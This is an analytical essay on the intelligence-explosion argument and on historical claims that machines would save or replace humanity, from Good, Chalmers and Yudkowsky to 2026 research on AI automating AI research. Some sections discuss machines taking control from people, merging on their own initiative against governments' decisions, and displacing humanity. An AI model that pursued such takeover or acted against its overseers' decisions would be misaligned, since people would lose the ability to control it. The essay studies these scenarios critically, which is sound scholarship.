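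A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument. A superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone believes this conclusion. A pupil's brain has a limited capacity, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A defender of Good can reply that machine designers are free to change the brain's capacity. That seems a real difference, but the defender needs facts about machines to establish it, because the two arguments have the same form.

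#### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought the question was how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He called these gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment". To explain why their size matters so much, he described the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

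Each neutron in a reactor can split an atom and release more neutrons. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each one leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from later decays, and without these delayed neutrons k was below 1. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

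Yudkowsky used the comparison to separate three possibilities:

- **k below 1.** Most problems require exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so self-improvement soon peters out. Millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI speeds up economic growth gradually, and no single machine contributes more than a small part of the total progress.
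- **k well above 1.** A machine reinvests its gains quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without having to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to take high returns from improving intelligence seriously. First, people have invented agriculture, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. Steady growth in human economies may therefore be a poor guide to a machine that can improve its own equivalent of a brain. Second, human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so natural selection had not run into steeply diminishing returns. He called this account "incredibly oversimplified".

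This is a good answer to anyone who infers from human history that machines cannot improve quickly, but it does not establish that k is above 1. Evolution's record stops at the human level, so it cannot show how hard the next step would be. The evidence from chess is mixed. Exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in a given program's rating, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But chess algorithms have recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and a machine that can invent better algorithms does not have to rely on computing power alone. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

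### Speed and the measurement of intelligence

Another objection to Chalmers's premise about fast hardware is that a machine whose generations each take half as long as the last may just be thinking faster. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a simulated society running on ever faster computers. If the people in it and their surroundings all speed up equally, they will notice only that the outside world appears to slow down. Someone watching from outside will see an explosion of speed, with the society's affairs accelerating until they become incomprehensible, even though nobody in it has become more intelligent.

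Walsh made the same objection, adapting an example from Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence takes years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not be able to replace.

Chalmers replied that speed could have much the same effect as intelligence. He argued that a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did with hundreds of geniuses over five years would be many levels beyond us, whether or not we call it superintelligent. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the machine would save or replace humanity, since that depends on what the machine can do. It is less useful for showing that the explosion would happen, because a machine that is only fast might keep failing at the same problems its designers couldn't solve.

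The reply also leaves out the project's physical work, such as producing uranium and plutonium, much of which would not go faster if the scientists thought faster. Hutter made the more general point that if a machine speeds up while its environment does not, it has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. There may be a limit to what any amount of thought can extract from limited information. Such a limit would prevent the generations in the example above from continuing to halve in length.

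Intelligence also has no agreed unit. Walsh pointed out that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. If a machine improves by 50% every two years, its capability is 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, while the base-10 logarithm of its capability rises by about 0.18 each time. The same machine could be described as growing explosively or steadily. But some growth is explosive even on a logarithmic scale. If each generation brings the same 50% improvement but takes half as long as the last, the logarithm rises by 0.18 in two years, then in one, then in six months, and passes every limit within four years.

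Hutter showed that the choice of scale can also make bounded progress look like an explosion. Suppose perfect play at chess counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program gets steadily closer to it. Its score, I, can never pass 1. But if we measure the same play by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, a program at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity as the play approaches perfection.

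Chalmers acknowledged the problem and restricted his argument to measures that roughly match our intuitions. He also gave a version that needs no general measure of intelligence. It starts with a self-amplifying ability, perhaps programming, where a system with more of the ability can create systems with more still. If programming explodes and enough of it always brings more of another ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, then that ability will explode too. This version needs evidence that the two abilities go together, and Chalmers considered it an open question how far they do. He found it more plausible for doing science than for being happy. A machine could therefore become extremely good at designing machines and gain much less in other fields. Good's definition rules out a first machine this uneven, but its successors might develop unevenly.

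Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on the formal version of this definition an ideal agent, which he called AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but computers can get closer to it. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, even a modest program would reach the maximum, and no explosion could occur. The real world is far richer, and Hutter doubted that people are near the top of the scale, though he could not rule it out. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit. Both opinions are reasonable, though neither Hutter nor Chalmers claimed to have a proof.

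### Whether the machine would build its successor

A machine might be able to design a better one but not do so. Chalmers considered this the most likely kind of defeater. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in its interests. One machine that strongly valued building better ones would be enough to start the process, but only if it came before other machines that could restrain it.

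Yudkowsky recommended setting motives aside until we know how fast a machine could improve if it tried. There is little point in designing a machine not to want rapid improvement if no machine can improve rapidly. He also thought that most goals would give a machine a reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with nearly anything. If so, machines are less likely to be reluctant to improve in general, but this does not fully answer Chalmers, who worried that a machine might prefer to improve without handing over to a successor.

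### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi searched the record for anything resembling Good's explosion and found "exactly zero instances". He reported that experiments with self-improving systems had made modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers had originated every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025. He also estimated that annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

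Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. El Louadi also published a graph of AI progress with no sudden acceleration. He calculated its curve by putting the growth of computing power into a formula that assumes smooth progress, so the graph could not have shown an acceleration even if one had occurred.

Good predicted an explosion only once someone had built an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody had done so by 2025, so the absence of an explosion by then does not refute him. It does count against anyone who expected weaker systems to set one off, a possibility Chalmers had allowed in principle.

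By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research. Mikhail Burtsev notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that they write and debug code, propose experiments, analyse results and reproduce published papers. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026, that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September the company said that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Walsh's observation that deep learning owed its improvements to people was accurate in 2016 but no longer describes how researchers work.

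Anthropic's figures describe its own product, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects other researchers' reactions to Anthropic's claims about self-improvement. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw "some marketing" in the claims alongside sincere belief, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company MechanizeWork, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure only how much of the work AI does. A company could hand over 80% of its coding to AI and still improve its models at the same rate as before if something else was holding it back.

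People also disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement", the current term for AI improving AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human involvement. It is already happening by the broadest definition, but El Louadi was looking for sustained, autonomous improvement.

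#### How strong the feedback is

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight economists avoided the term and asked whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's "unquestionably" and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something blocks the feedback. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

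a + (b × c) > 1

Here the pace of algorithmic improvement changes by a% when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, and a falls below 1 when earlier progress makes further progress harder. The other two numbers describe the feedback through AI. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI becomes c% more capable, and when AI becomes 1% more capable, research speeds up by b%.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so AI speeds up its own development, but progress slows in percentage terms unless people supply more resources. If better AI helped research more, so that b was 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate by itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found a to be well below 1, so the outcome depends on whether the feedback through AI can make up the difference.

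Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents. On this estimate progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the 9% figure has been increasing. The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain, because two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration in METR's note as very loose and a first draft.

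Burtsev reached a similar condition independently. He defined a number, R, that tells us whether a small improvement in AI leads to larger or smaller improvements in later generations:

R = χa/σ

In his formula, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and other practical obstacles, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, 60% of the benefit survives, and research becomes 8% harder. Then R is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, and the effect fades with each generation. If 90% of the benefit survived, R would be about 1.1 and the effect would grow.

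Fast progress is therefore not evidence of an explosion. A company can improve its models quickly by spending heavily while R stays below 1, and R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Burtsev found that in his model the effect can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however much computing power researchers have. To go faster, they would have to shorten the cycle, as assumed in the earlier example of a 58-fold improvement in four years. If research becomes hard enough, R falls below 1 again and the acceleration ends, at least until someone finds a new approach.

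*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years. This is compatible with Cunningham's estimate because people still do a large part of software research today, so we cannot infer from a 2026 measurement what will happen after full automation.

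Sceptics expect obstacles to multiply before then. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. As researchers add more computing power and AI agents, more of the work is wasted or duplicated. The article cites Allen's complexity brake in support. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in the feedback, including human judgement about which experiments are worth running, the computing power to run them, and a shortage of good training data. METR's note does not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and concludes that a long, rapid acceleration is still possible.

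AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

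## The claim that human survival depends on the machine

The prospect that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion is not in itself a reason to build one. Good gave his reason in the first sentence of his 1965 paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." His next sentence is about how to design the machine, and he supports the claim only in a later paragraph and in his 1962 essay.

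"Depends" is a strong word because it means that humanity will not survive without the machine. Two pages later, Good wrote only that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". The two statements are compatible, since the machine could be necessary for survival without guaranteeing it. But the later statement does not establish the first, because humanity might also have a good chance of surviving without the machine.

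### Good's reasons

In 1962 Good expected people to let the machines tackle the most difficult problems of science, while human scientists might "have to take a back seat". He named medicine and information retrieval among the most pressing problems. He thought the machines could also make useful political and economic suggestions if they were properly "motivated". He said that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, in reply to the possible objection that a machine cannot have them because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. He added that machines might turn out to have feelings.

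Good did not say in either work which dangers made the machine necessary. The closest he came was in 1965, when he remarked that the machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", presumably disease and war. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat interprets Good as having had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind.

The Cold War may explain why survival was on Good's mind. He gave the first of the talks on which he based the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. He moved to the United States that year to work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the American government. Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, records that Good had left Manchester for government service in the 1940s partly because "the Cold War was heating up". But Good also told Banks that the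 Perceptron, an early neural network, and Donald Hebb's book on the brain had provoked him to write the 1965 paper.

### One machine for the world

In the 1962 essay, Good made his most specific proposal for preventing conflict. He wanted there to be only one machine sooner or later, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He observed that machines could communicate much faster than the members of a human committee, who have to talk. If the machines were connected closely enough, whether they counted as several or one would be a matter of definition.

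He considered what would happen if America and Russia built the first two ultraintelligent machines. The machines could meet at a "summit conference", possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

The joke makes it hard to know how seriously he meant the plan. A world government might well have removed the danger of nuclear war between the two countries, but the difficulty is who would decide to merge the machines. If the machines merged on their own initiative, they would take the most important decision in foreign policy away from the governments that built them, and it is unclear why they would then submit to the United Nations. If the governments kept control, they would have to agree to the merger, and two governments that trusted each other enough to share their most powerful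 machine could probably have agreed to disarm without one. The United Nations could not have forced them, since both had a veto in the Security Council.

### A megakeynes

Good expected the first machine to be very expensive, so in 1965 he tried to estimate what it would be worth. He started from C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought it might not be extravagant to value it at a "megakeynes", a million times Keynes's value.

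That is £10¹⁷, or about £30 million for each person alive at the time. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of Keynes's value, to build the machine. This is £100 million, then about $280 million, which is less than a three-hundredth of the $100 billion he thought simulating a brain might cost. He added that even this sum might be difficult to raise "without first building the machine!"

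He thought that a minute chance of success would justify spending it. If success is worth a megakeynes and the attempt costs a millikeynes, the attempt is worth making whenever the chance of success is better than

10⁸ / 10¹⁷ = 1 in 1,000,000,000

This calculation assumes that the machine's expected value is positive. Suppose that a machine that turns out badly does a megakeynes of harm, and let q be the chance that it turns out well. The expected value of a finished machine is then q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, megakeynes, which is +0.2 if q is 60% and −0.2 if q is 40%. In the second case, the expected harm from a project with a one in a hundred million chance of producing the machine would exceed its entire budget, and it would be worth paying to stop the project. With stakes this large, whether the project is worth funding depends almost entirely on whether the machine's expected value is positive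 or negative, and Good had just said that he did not know which it was.

The comparison with Keynes also depends on people listening to the machine. Much of the value of Keynes's ideas came from governments acting on them, so a machine with better ideas but no influence would be worth much less.

### The premises

Good never set out his argument for the survival claim in steps. A version that fits what he wrote is:

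1. Humanity faces dangers that will destroy it unless it has the help of an intelligence greater than its own.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could deal with these dangers.
3. People can build the machine before the dangers destroy them.
4. The machine will not bring a danger as great as the ones it removes.
5. Humanity's survival therefore depends on building the machine early.

The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which is nearly the same as the conclusion. The other premises are needed to show that the machine could save humanity. If it could not help, or could not be built in time, humanity would die out with or without it. If it posed an equal danger of its own, it might destroy humanity instead.

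#### Whether humanity needs the help

Nuclear war was the obvious danger in 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided one for the rest of the Cold War without an ultraintelligent machine, which is evidence against the view that nuclear war would soon destroy humanity. It is weaker evidence against a smaller risk. If the chance of a fatal war was 1% a year, humanity had a 77% chance of surviving from 1965 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Over a thousand years, the same yearly risk would make survival almost impossible.

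The claim also requires "fatal" to mean fatal to everyone. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending the species, and the diseases doctors were fighting in the 1960s had never come close to ending it. Rapid medical progress would be a very good reason to want the machine, but it is not evidence that humanity will die out without it.

Good also knew of other ways to increase the intelligence available to people, such as breeding geniuses. In 1965 he expected that people and computers working very closely together would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. He did not explain why such partnerships, or an ordinary treaty, could not deal with the dangers he had in mind.

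#### Whether the machine could help

The machine's scientific ability follows fairly directly from Good's definition. If research can find a cure for a disease, a machine far better than any human at research should have a better chance of finding it. The arms race was a different kind of problem, because everyone knew that the danger would go away if both sides gave up their weapons, but neither trusted the other to do so.

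A machine might design a method of inspection that both sides could trust, or find terms that no human negotiator had thought of. However, in the 1962 essay the machine only makes suggestions. Good seems to have seen the problem, since he wrote that the machines' advice would have to be sensible and that the machines should come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". People might then defer to them, but for the survival claim to hold, two hostile governments would have to do so at once.

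#### Whether it would come in time

In 1962 Good guessed that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the end of the century. He also expected that what people and computers had achieved together by about 1980 would attract large grants, which would therefore come after his original date for the machine.

Good wrote that survival depended on the "early" construction of the machine, but he did not say how great the danger was. The urgency of building the machine depends heavily on the size of that danger. For illustration, the table uses a constant yearly risk of extinction without the machine.

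| Risk each year | Chance of lasting from 1965 to 2000 | Risk added by a ten-year delay | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% | 37% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 3% | 65% | Practically none |

If the risk is 10% a year, a machine that arrives in 2000 will almost certainly be too late. If it is 0.1%, humanity may well need help in the long run, but waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by only one percentage point, and waiting would be sensible if it made the machine even slightly safer. The case for hurrying is strongest between these rates. Even at 1% a year, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from the machine itself by more than about ten percentage points.

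#### Whether it would bring a greater danger

Good admitted in 1962 that the machines would create problems. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots for ordinary work. He wrote that the machines would *need* to give useful political and economic advice to compensate for the problems that their own existence had created.

These problems do not refute the survival claim, because neither is as bad as extinction. Some of Good's contemporaries thought that unemployment, at least, had a solution that did not require superhuman intelligence. In the essay that follows Good's in the anthology, Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would willingly give up half their pay to have a job.

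But in 1965, right after valuing the machine at a megakeynes, Good also mentioned the possibility "that the human race will become redundant". He hoped the machines might solve the social problems they created, and he thought people would fear and respect them and "perhaps even" love them. This does not address redundancy, because a machine that has made people redundant may have no reason to solve that problem for them, and they may no longer be able to make it do so.

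### Moravec's argument from growth

Good's claim seems to rest on the dangers of his own time, while Moravec's 1988 argument would apply in any century. Moravec argued that a culture has little choice but to build intelligent machines, despite the threat they pose, because "the universe is one random event after another", in a passage quoted by lukeprog. Sooner or later, he wrote, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the earth, the sun will expand, invaders will come from the stars, or a black hole will swallow the galaxy. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture is better at detecting and dealing with such dangers. Larger events also happen less often, so a culture that grows rapidly enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

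"Finite" here means greater than zero, and the mathematics supports him. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risks of destruction in successive centuries. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If the risk stays at 1% a century, this product shrinks towards zero, so destruction is certain in the end. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. But if it falls more slowly, to a half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the product still goes to zero. A culture therefore has to become safer quickly, which is why Moravec wrote of growing "rapidly enough".

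Moravec gave a reason why a culture might need to become more capable without limit, even if no particular disaster is close. Because his argument doesn't assume a close disaster, it gives little support to Good's claim that the machine must be built "early". The sun will not expand for billions of years, and large asteroids rarely hit the earth, so a culture that spent an extra century learning to build its machines safely would run only a small additional risk from such events. A deadly virus could come sooner, but Moravec gave no estimate of when.

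People might also protect themselves from an asteroid by settling in space, without superhuman machines. Moravec answered this in an earlier version of the argument, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He expected human colonies in space, but thought that once machines could match human performance, they would be much cheaper to keep there because they need no air or artificial gravity. Communities with more machines would expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. He wrote that trying to hobble this growth was "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide".

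The word "suicide" leaves unclear whose survival he meant. Good wrote of "the survival of man", but Moravec expected the universe to go to a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes". In a passage from his 1988 book, reproduced on organism.earth, he described a future in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". He thought the machines could preserve the information in our minds and genes, and even recreate a human community if an occasion arose.

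Moravec's argument is a coherent reason to build the machines for someone who mainly wants human culture to continue, but it is close to a reason against building them for someone who wants human beings to continue. Building them would replace a remote danger of extinction with a near certainty of being outgrown. The argument therefore cannot simply stand in for the missing defence of Good's opening sentence.

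### From survival to extinction

Late in life Good withdrew the sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, it asked him for a biography, and he wrote one in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his friend and assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes the part about the 1965 paper. In it Good repeated the paper's opening sentence, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and wrote that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

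Barrat's quotation is the evidence for this wording. Barrat also believes that an intelligence explosion would end badly, but he quotes Good directly. Before Pendleton found the document, she had also told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. In March 2005, Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper as a three-page technical report, with "survival" still in the first sentence. This is weak evidence that Good had changed his mind again, because a reprint normally keeps the original text.

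With "extinction" in place of "survival", the old sentence becomes "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Literally, this means that humanity will die out only if someone builds the machine early. Good's remark about the machines taking over suggests he meant that humanity will probably die out if someone does build it. The literal reading implies that humanity doesn't need rescuing, while the likelier one leaves that open and implies only that the machine isn't safe.

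His mention of the Cold War suggests he may have had doubts about both. By 1998 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the danger that had made the machine seem necessary was smaller. But he now thought rivalry between countries would make people lose control, whereas in 1962 he had hoped two rival machines would join and bring about world government.

Barrat calls this a U-turn, which describes the sentence fairly but exaggerates the change in Good's thinking, since Good had allowed for both Utopia and extermination in 1959. In the 1998 notes, he changed his view of how likely each outcome was. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good gave no figure for the new odds and cited no discovery about machines to explain the change.

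Few readers would have noticed the reversal, because many later writers leave out the sentence Good reversed. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, starts quoting the paper at its definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Someone who knows only that passage learns what Good thought the machine would do, but not that he once believed humanity would perish without it.

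## The claim that the machine would replace the human race

Good predicted extinction in his revised sentence of 1998, but most of the early writers who expected machines to replace people meant something less final. They described four outcomes, often in the same sentence. People might lose control of their own affairs, have no economic use, die out, or give way to another form of life, perhaps by merging with it. Each could happen without the other three, so an argument for one is not necessarily an argument for the rest.

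### Four outcomes

People lose control if machines make the important decisions and nobody can reverse them. Turing (1951) predicted this outcome in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should then "expect the machines to take control" (quoted by lukeprog), and mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* as a source of the same idea. He thought intellectuals would worry about their jobs, but he did not predict that anyone would die. He also remarked in 1951 that people would feel humbled even by subservient machines, but there he was talking about pride and did not predict any of the four outcomes.

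In a 1966 passage that lukeprog quotes, Cade argued that a government might lose control to a machine without a fight. A state could restrict the information its machine received, but the machine would then make worse political and economic decisions. A state that gave its machine all the information would virtually surrender the government to it, and rival states would have to do the same or submit. People living under Cade's "mechanical ministers" could still have jobs, homes and children.

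Minsky was less definite about control. In a passage that Clarke quoted in *Playboy* in 1968, Minsky thought it unreasonable to suppose that people could always compete with machines "in wit and wisdom", but he left open whether people could keep some control, "assuming that we would want to". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines tolerated them, perhaps as pets. Minsky later disputed the quotation, so the 1968 passage is better evidence of what he thought.

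People become economically redundant when nobody will pay for anything they can do. Clarke predicted in Playboy that long before the late twenty-first century, even a superior person's talents would be as hard to sell as muscle power. He made an exception for a few jobs that need dexterity and alertness, such as gardening, fishing and construction, though he thought trained apes might take many of those. He did not expect people to be poor, and joked that future generations would take for granted a basic income from birth, equivalent to $100,000 a year in 1984 currency. Economically redundant people could still own the machines and vote on what to do with them, unlike a slave, who has no control over his life because somebody else wants his work.

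In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one, but machines could also cause extinction without taking over. If scientists asked a machine to design a vaccine and the design contained a mistake, the resulting virus could kill everybody. People would have been in charge and had work to do until the end, and the machine would stop when its power supply failed, so nothing would take their place. Clarke came close to predicting extinction in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) reproduces much of the chapter from the 1999 edition and notes some of Clarke's changes. Clarke wrote that machines might one day think humankind "off the face of the Earth".

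Succession means that another form of life becomes the most capable one, whether or not people survive. Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to lose control and become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", but probably to be better off than before. The machines would still need people as servants to supply fuel, make repairs and build new machines.

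In Playboy, Clarke described a milder form of succession. A small human population would live mostly as nomads in a world returning to wilderness, and the machines would have a separate culture at the bottom of the sea or in orbit. The two societies would have constant but light contact and nothing to fight about. He compared the people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper within a larger society while rejecting much of its technology.

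People might also be replaced by gradually becoming machines themselves. Clarke credited the physicist J. D. Bernal with proposing in 1929 that mechanical parts could replace more and more of the human body, until perhaps only the brain was left. Clarke doubted that the combination would last, because he thought the living part would eventually become a hindrance and be discarded. Lem also wrote about people choosing to give up their human nature. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014) quotes his novella *Golem XIV*, in which a supercomputer tells its human audience that "in casting off man, man will save himself". The essay treats this as Lem's own opinion, which is plausible but uncertain because the speaker is a fictional machine.

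Whether such a change counts as replacement depends on what we mean by the human race. The biological species would be gone, but the people and what they care about might still exist in a different form.

Lukasiewicz's 1974 sentence covers loss of control, redundancy and succession, but not extinction. In his 1970 paper, Good imagined the machines taking over and people becoming redundant and "ultimately extinct".

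Redundancy can reduce a population without hostility. People bred far fewer horses after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. But horses did not control their own breeding. Redundancy would reduce the human population only if somebody else controlled people's food supply or reproduction, or if people chose to have fewer children.

Clarke considered this last possibility in Playboy. He asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines, and noted that zero was a possible answer. He settled on a million, starting from the astronomer Fred Hoyle's remark that there was no point in having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. The population, then over three billion, could fall that far without anyone being killed. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and three billion would fall to a million in fewer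 than twelve generations, or about 290 years at Clarke's rate of four generations a century.

### The argument from evolution

Butler and Clarke both reasoned from the history of life. Neither set the argument out in steps, but a general version is:

1. When two kinds of creature compete for the same things, the more capable kind displaces the less capable.
2. Machines will become more capable than people.
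3. Machines and people will compete for the same things.
4. Machines will therefore displace people.

Butler argued that machines were growing more capable by pointing to how fast they had changed. They had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, while animals and plants had changed very slowly. He thought machines changed faster because people choose which ones to keep, and human choice works faster than natural selection. He also compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to an organ that has lost its use, since the knob had once been a broad, flat base that protected the table from the heat.

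The comparison explains well why machines improve, but Butler had no example of a machine with any intellect. He expected machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power" to do for them what intellect had done for people, but this was a guess, because an engine can become far more powerful without becoming more intelligent.

Clarke's evidence in "The Obsolescence of Man" was about materials. Living cells are slow and bulky compared with electronic parts, and von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient. Clarke concluded that a computer equal to a human brain need be no bigger than a matchbox. He also thought the eye was a poor camera, since a reader who stares at the middle letter of "photography" cannot see both ends clearly. The body also has to grow from a single cell and rebuild itself continually, which leaves it less energy for thinking. These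 are good reasons to think that machines can have better parts than people, but weaker evidence that machines will think better, since any cheap camera takes a sharper picture than the eye without understanding what is in it.

Machines may not have to be much cleverer than people to displace them. In a 1988 passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec wrote that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in competition. This argument again assumes that machines and people would have something to compete for.

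Clarke also drew on prehistory, arguing that ape-men who used sticks and stones did better if they walked upright and had nimble hands. It was therefore more accurate to say that tools invented man than the reverse. In his view, the ape-men had doomed themselves by discovering tools, and people were now doing the same, except that the tool itself would be their successor. He also imagined the Neanderthals complaining about the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

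The ape-men and the Neanderthals disappeared in different ways. Some of the ape-men had descendants who became human, so they disappeared roughly as a child does by growing up, which resembles a gradual merger with machines. Clarke based his slogan about tools on the ape-men, but the displacement of people by a separate kind of machine would be closer to what happened to the Neanderthals, who gave way to another kind of people already living alongside them.

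Clarke (2003), in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, repeated the argument but distinguished the "extinction" of the human species from its "rendering into irrelevance". He added a parallel from space travel, in which dogs and chimpanzees went up first, then people, and since the last Moon landing only machines had left for other worlds. He thought this too remarkable to be a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that engineers used animals to find out whether the flight was safe, and later sent probes because probes need no food, air or return journey. People made these choices, so the sequence reflects the cost of space travel and isn't evidence about who will rule the earth.

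#### Whether machines and people would compete

One objection to this claim was that machines don't eat, breathe or need farmland, so they might leave people alone. Clarke made a strong version of this objection, although he believed machines would succeed humans. He estimated that if the known universe were shrunk to the size of the earth, the part where people can live without protection would be about as big as an atom. Machines can tolerate extreme temperatures and wait centuries to reach a distant star. Clarke therefore expected their future to be in space. In Playboy, he imagined that they might leave altogether and make people masters of the solar system again, "perhaps reluctant ones".

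This shows that there is plenty of room elsewhere, but the machines would start on earth, where they and people would both need energy and minerals. Even if most of the machines left, the few that stayed could cause a conflict. A more capable species can also destroy a less capable one without needing the same food or habitat, as long as it has a use for the other's body or land. Clarke admired whales and porpoises for having returned to the sea, where they lived in "simpleminded and innocent ecstasy", but people had been hunting whales for centuries for their oil.

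Butler's better reason to expect peace was that machines and people depended on each other. If humanity died, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, because they could not feed or reproduce themselves. He therefore thought they would treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat their livestock. He added that machines could not eat people, but the comparison is still not entirely reassuring.

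Butler saw that this protection might not last. Machines already helped to make other machines, and people had an interest in making them better at it. If people kept improving machines until they could repair and reproduce themselves, the machines would no longer need people for either purpose, and people would have removed their own protection.

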